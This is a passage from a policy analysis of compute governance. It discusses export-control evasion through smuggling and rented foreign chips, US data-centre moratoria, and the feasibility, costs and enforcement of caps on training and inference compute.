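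In the 15 months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Stewart writes that the gap of more than $3 billion fits known smuggling cases but doesn't prove diversion. Bloomberg's reporting raised similar suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

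AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis more recently put the total at over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

Renting chips abroad became just as important. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) described. According to an October 2026 forecast, made before the new rule, China would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)).

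If Washington enforces the November rule, it will take away much of that capacity. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese labs may respond by training their models at home and running inference overseas. That would make sense because the rule targets large blocks of chips, and a provider can split inference into many small rentals. A foreign company can also host an open-weight Chinese model without renting anything to its developer.

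Chinese developers also got more out of the chips they had. According to SemiAnalysis, the shortage is part of the reason they serve very large batches of users together and use separate groups of chips for processing inputs and generating outputs. American providers use large batches too, so Chinese companies would probably have adopted some of these methods without the shortage.

Switching to Chinese chips took longer. After Nvidia's sales to China resumed in 2025, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware and that Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By September 2026, DeepSeek reportedly planned to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Hart reports that China aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI capacity by 2030. To reach that, its capacity would have to grow by about 40% to 55% a year from June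 2026, much slower than the world's recent pace.

The export controls are weak evidence about a ceiling on total AI use, because they redistributed chips between countries and barely changed the number in the world. Nvidia could sell almost everything it made, so the chips that China went without could run AI elsewhere. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, American rules also require officials to refuse a licence if a Chinese order would take chips from American customers.

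### Local and national limits on data centres

Voters in the United States have begun to oppose data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, water use and noise. By the day after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond, Oklahoma, then extended its moratorium until June 2027. Memphis, where Colossus 1 stands, already had a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules.

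State governments could restrict data centres further. Of 34 newly elected governors, 12 support a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico have called for pauses or conditional restrictions. Texas matters most, because the property company JLL expects it to overtake northern Virginia as the world's largest data-centre market by 2030 (Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)). Governors may do less than they promised, because they will need legislatures and regulators to carry out their plans.

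The United States has no national moratorium on building AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt construction of new ones, and a similar proposal will probably come before the new Congress. The Democrats have won both chambers, but only 61 of the 393 congressional winners examined by Data Center Watch support a ban or moratorium at any level of government. President Trump could also veto a bill.

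Milder measures have better prospects. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centres that need at least 150 megawatts pay for the grid connections and upgrades they require. The bipartisan GRID Act would go further and bar new sites of 20 megawatts or more from the grid, so operators would have to generate their own electricity or build smaller sites.

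A limit on the size of each data centre would restrict training more than inference. A 20-megawatt site could still hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1's efficiency. That is plenty for inference, since a single rack can run a trillion-parameter model and a provider can spread its racks over many sites. The largest training runs need far more chips working together.

Even a complete national moratorium on new data centres would leave existing ones running. Suppose the world's raw computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, from 10 units to 26, with 72% of the 16 new units meant for the United States. If a US moratorium kept all of those units from being installed anywhere, capacity would grow to only about 14.5 units, or 1.45-fold. The real effect would be much smaller than this maximum, because operators could put new chips in old buildings and manufacturers could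 ship the rest abroad.

Construction would probably move first to states without a moratorium. In Virginia and Pennsylvania, the winners of congressional races mostly prefer setting conditions on data centres to banning them. Building abroad is harder to predict. The Gulf states have energy and money, but Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI. Users would hardly notice a move, since a chatbot can answer from another continent with little delay. But moving sites takes time, so a moratorium could delay capacity by months or years without lowering its eventual level.

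### The case for governing computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for using chips to govern AI. Unlike data and algorithms, AI's other main inputs, chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms make them. "Excludable" means that a government can stop someone from having them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.

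The record since 2024 supports this argument, with some qualifications. Analysts found and measured Horinger from space, but their 90% interval for its capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so satellite images can reveal a large site but can't show whether it exceeds a precise cap. The export controls kept most advanced chips out of China, but smugglers supplied perhaps a third of what it had. The H20 shows that governments can count chips accurately and still choose the wrong measure for inference. TSMC's dominance of chip production remains the clearest advantage for a regulator, at least until Chinese manufacturers catch up.

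Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use this control. They could gain visibility, for example through a register of chips or reports on large training runs. They could allocate computing power to particular users or purposes. They could also enforce rules by denying chips to those who break them, possibly through mechanisms built into the hardware. Some of these ideas need years of research before anyone could rely on them.

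Later proposals would mostly strengthen the export controls. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called for tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory and for location verification, which would reveal whether a chip had left the country where its buyer was supposed to use it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for requiring sellers of computing power to check who their customers are, as banks do. Both proposals would affect who has access to chips, for inference and training alike, but would not limit how much an approved customer could use.

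Most proposed caps apply to training. Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used to train a model. Governments would track chips and verify how their owners used them, but people could keep using existing AI applications. Amodei's proposed speed limits also target development.

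A limit on training compute can miss a large amount of inference. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In October 2025, OpenAI used about that many operations for inference every day. Inference doesn't count towards the threshold, even if it runs millions of agents.

A government could cap inference by limiting the total number of chips or the chip-hours each provider may use for customers. The first method is simpler because officials don't need to know what the chips are doing. The second would require them to distinguish inference from training, and the two overlap. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. A company could describe this work as training under an inference cap, or as inference under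 a training cap.

### Cost, privacy, power and enforcement

Any effective cap would be expensive. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the November rule, which mainly affects one country. A worldwide cap on inference would affect everyone who uses AI, including hospitals and schools unless officials exempted them.

Those exceptions would make the privacy problem worse. A regulator could count chip-hours without reading anyone's messages, but to exempt medical use, for example, it would need to know what customers were doing. Companies could then have to reveal private conversations or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend excluding small amounts of computing from any scheme and using methods that protect privacy.

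They also warn that control over chips could concentrate power. If AI becomes essential to most work, the officials who allocate computing power will have great influence over which companies and countries prosper. The H200 policy is an early example, since the US government offered access to chips in return for a quarter of the sales revenue. A safety cap could become a similar source of money or bargaining power, and large companies would find it easier than small ones to negotiate exemptions.

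Enforcement is probably the hardest problem. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of the chips diverted to China, though it considers 10% to 80% plausible. A worldwide cap would probably be harder to enforce than the export controls, for which American officials had Nvidia's sales records and a clear target. It would also need the cooperation of China, which is building its own chip industry so that it no longer depends on American permission.

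Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between the two keeps changing. The same problem affects a cap meant to limit total AI use. If the compute needed for a given task halved every year, a fixed stock of chips could do eight times as many of those tasks after three years. A government that wanted to hold AI use steady would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would mean taking working chips out of service.
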